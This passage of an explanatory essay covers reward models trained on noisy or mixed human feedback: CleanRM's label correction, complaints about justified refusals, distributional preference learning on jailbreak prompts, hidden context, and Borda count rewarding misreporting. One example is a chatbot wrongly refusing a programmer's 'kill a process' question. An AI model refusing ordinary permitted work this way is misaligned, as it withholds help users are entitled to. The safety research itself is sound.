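3. It adjusts the network to reduce that cost, which pushes the corrected feedback towards the expert's labels on similar answers.
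4. It trains the reward model with a formula that corrects for the estimated errors. If the estimates are right, the training objective is on average the same as it would be with perfect labels.

The researchers tested this on three datasets, keeping 5% of the correct labels and flipping some of the rest. The table shows how well each reward model predicted the correct labels on new examples. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

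| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| CleanRM's correction with one error rate for all answers | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| TrainRef, the best rival method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The second row shows why the rates need to vary. The researchers also trained the chatbot Qwen3-8B with reward models built from PKU-SafeRLHF. Its safety score on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, was 0.67 without the correction and 0.79 with CleanRM.

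A program introduced all the mistakes in these datasets, so the results don't show how well the method would handle real complaints. For a dataset of HelpSteer's size, 5% is over 1,800 labels. A company could probably afford that many, but it would also have to decide what a correct label is. The researchers based PKU-SafeRLHF's labels on how harmful an answer was. If a user marked down a refusal because she wanted the harmful answer, CleanRM would treat her feedback as an error, even though it correctly reported what she wanted.

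### Anger at a justified refusal

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to get into his former partner's email account and sends several angry messages when it refuses. Like the tenant who wanted a neighbour's radiator off out of spite, he is sincere, and his anger is good evidence of what he wants. The reason for refusing him therefore has to be something other than doubt about his preferences.

His anger is much weaker evidence that the refusal was wrong. Suppose 70% of people complain when a chatbot refuses a harmless request and 60% complain when it refuses a harmful one. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and if 10% of refusals are mistaken, a complaint raises the probability of a mistake only to about 11%. The system can discount his complaint on this question once somebody has defined which requests it should refuse.

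One possible rule counts the preferences of everyone the answer affects. If the instructions benefit him by 5 and harm his former partner by 50, the chatbot should refuse. But she isn't part of the conversation, so no chat log will contain her complaint, and the designers have to include her interests themselves. Another rule has the chatbot refuse certain kinds of request whatever the user wants. This avoids estimating the harm in each case, but the chatbot will sometimes turn away someone locked out of her own account. Harsanyi's exclusion of spiteful preferences is also a rule of this kind.

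Neither rule means that a company should discard every complaint about a refusal. A programmer who asks how to kill a process and gets a warning about violence can point out that a process is a program. The chatbot can check her explanation, which shows that the rule never covered her request.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows what reward models can learn from sincere feedback without such a rule. The researchers trained three reward models on a dataset in which raters compared chatbot answers, half the time for helpfulness and half the time for harmlessness. They then gave each model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, one safe and one harmful.

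| Feedback used in training | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about helpfulness on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer about half the time, since complying is usually more helpful than refusing. Adding the harmlessness ratings cut that rate to a quarter, but only because those raters applied a different standard. The combined model had no information about which standard each rater had used.

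DRIFT could in principle teach a model to stop refusing, because it treats any answer that drew a complaint as one to avoid. Wang and colleagues found no such effect, and jailbreaks succeeded about as rarely after training as before. But refusals are very rare in WildChat, so the training included few complaints about them. The model also wrote the preferred answers itself, and these may have been refusals too.

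### When users want different things

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but isn't available to the reward model. Each rater's unrecorded standard is one example, and the rater's identity is often another. In their main example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and 80% of its users have high incomes. When the company asks whether users want to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students, most say no, and the chatbot learns to leave it out.

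Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income one, and leaving it out is worth 0 to both. Mentioning it is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 on average, so the chatbot should do it. But people prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so a standard reward model scores that answer higher. It would do the same if the grant were worth 1,000 to each low-income student, because a comparison records only which answer a person prefers, not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons can always recover the average value.

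They also prove that standard training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users are programmers who want working code quickly and 40% are students who want to understand it:

| Answer | Programmers' ranking | Students' ranking | Average share preferring it to each other answer |
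|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 1st | 3rd | 60% |
| Code with an explanation | 2nd | 1st | 70% |
| Explanation only | 3rd | 2nd | 20% |

Code with an explanation wins, although users prefer code alone by 60% to 40%. That may be a good compromise, but code alone would have won if the company had left out the third answer, which is nobody's first choice.

The programmers can also get their way by lying. If they claim to like code with an explanation least, its score falls to 40% and code alone wins with 60%. Borda count is known to reward this kind of misreporting, so complaints from people who understand how the system learns may be less honest than other complaints.

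Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that people judged the answer by different standards. In the jailbreak experiment, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness ratings and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness ratings, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The method can therefore detect that a dataset mixes different aims even if nobody recorded them.

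They then ranked answers by the bottom of the range, so that an answer did badly if any sizeable group of raters disliked it. With one version of the model, this cut how often it preferred harmful answers from 32.1% to 13.4% without making it less accurate on helpfulness. But the same approach would fail the low-income students. The worst score for mentioning the grant is −1 and the worst score for leaving it out is 0, so the chatbot would leave it out. It could do better by asking students whether they need help paying for college, because most would have no reason to hide the answer. But the man who wants to read his former partner's email has a reason to lie, and if the chatbot asks, he can say that the account is his.
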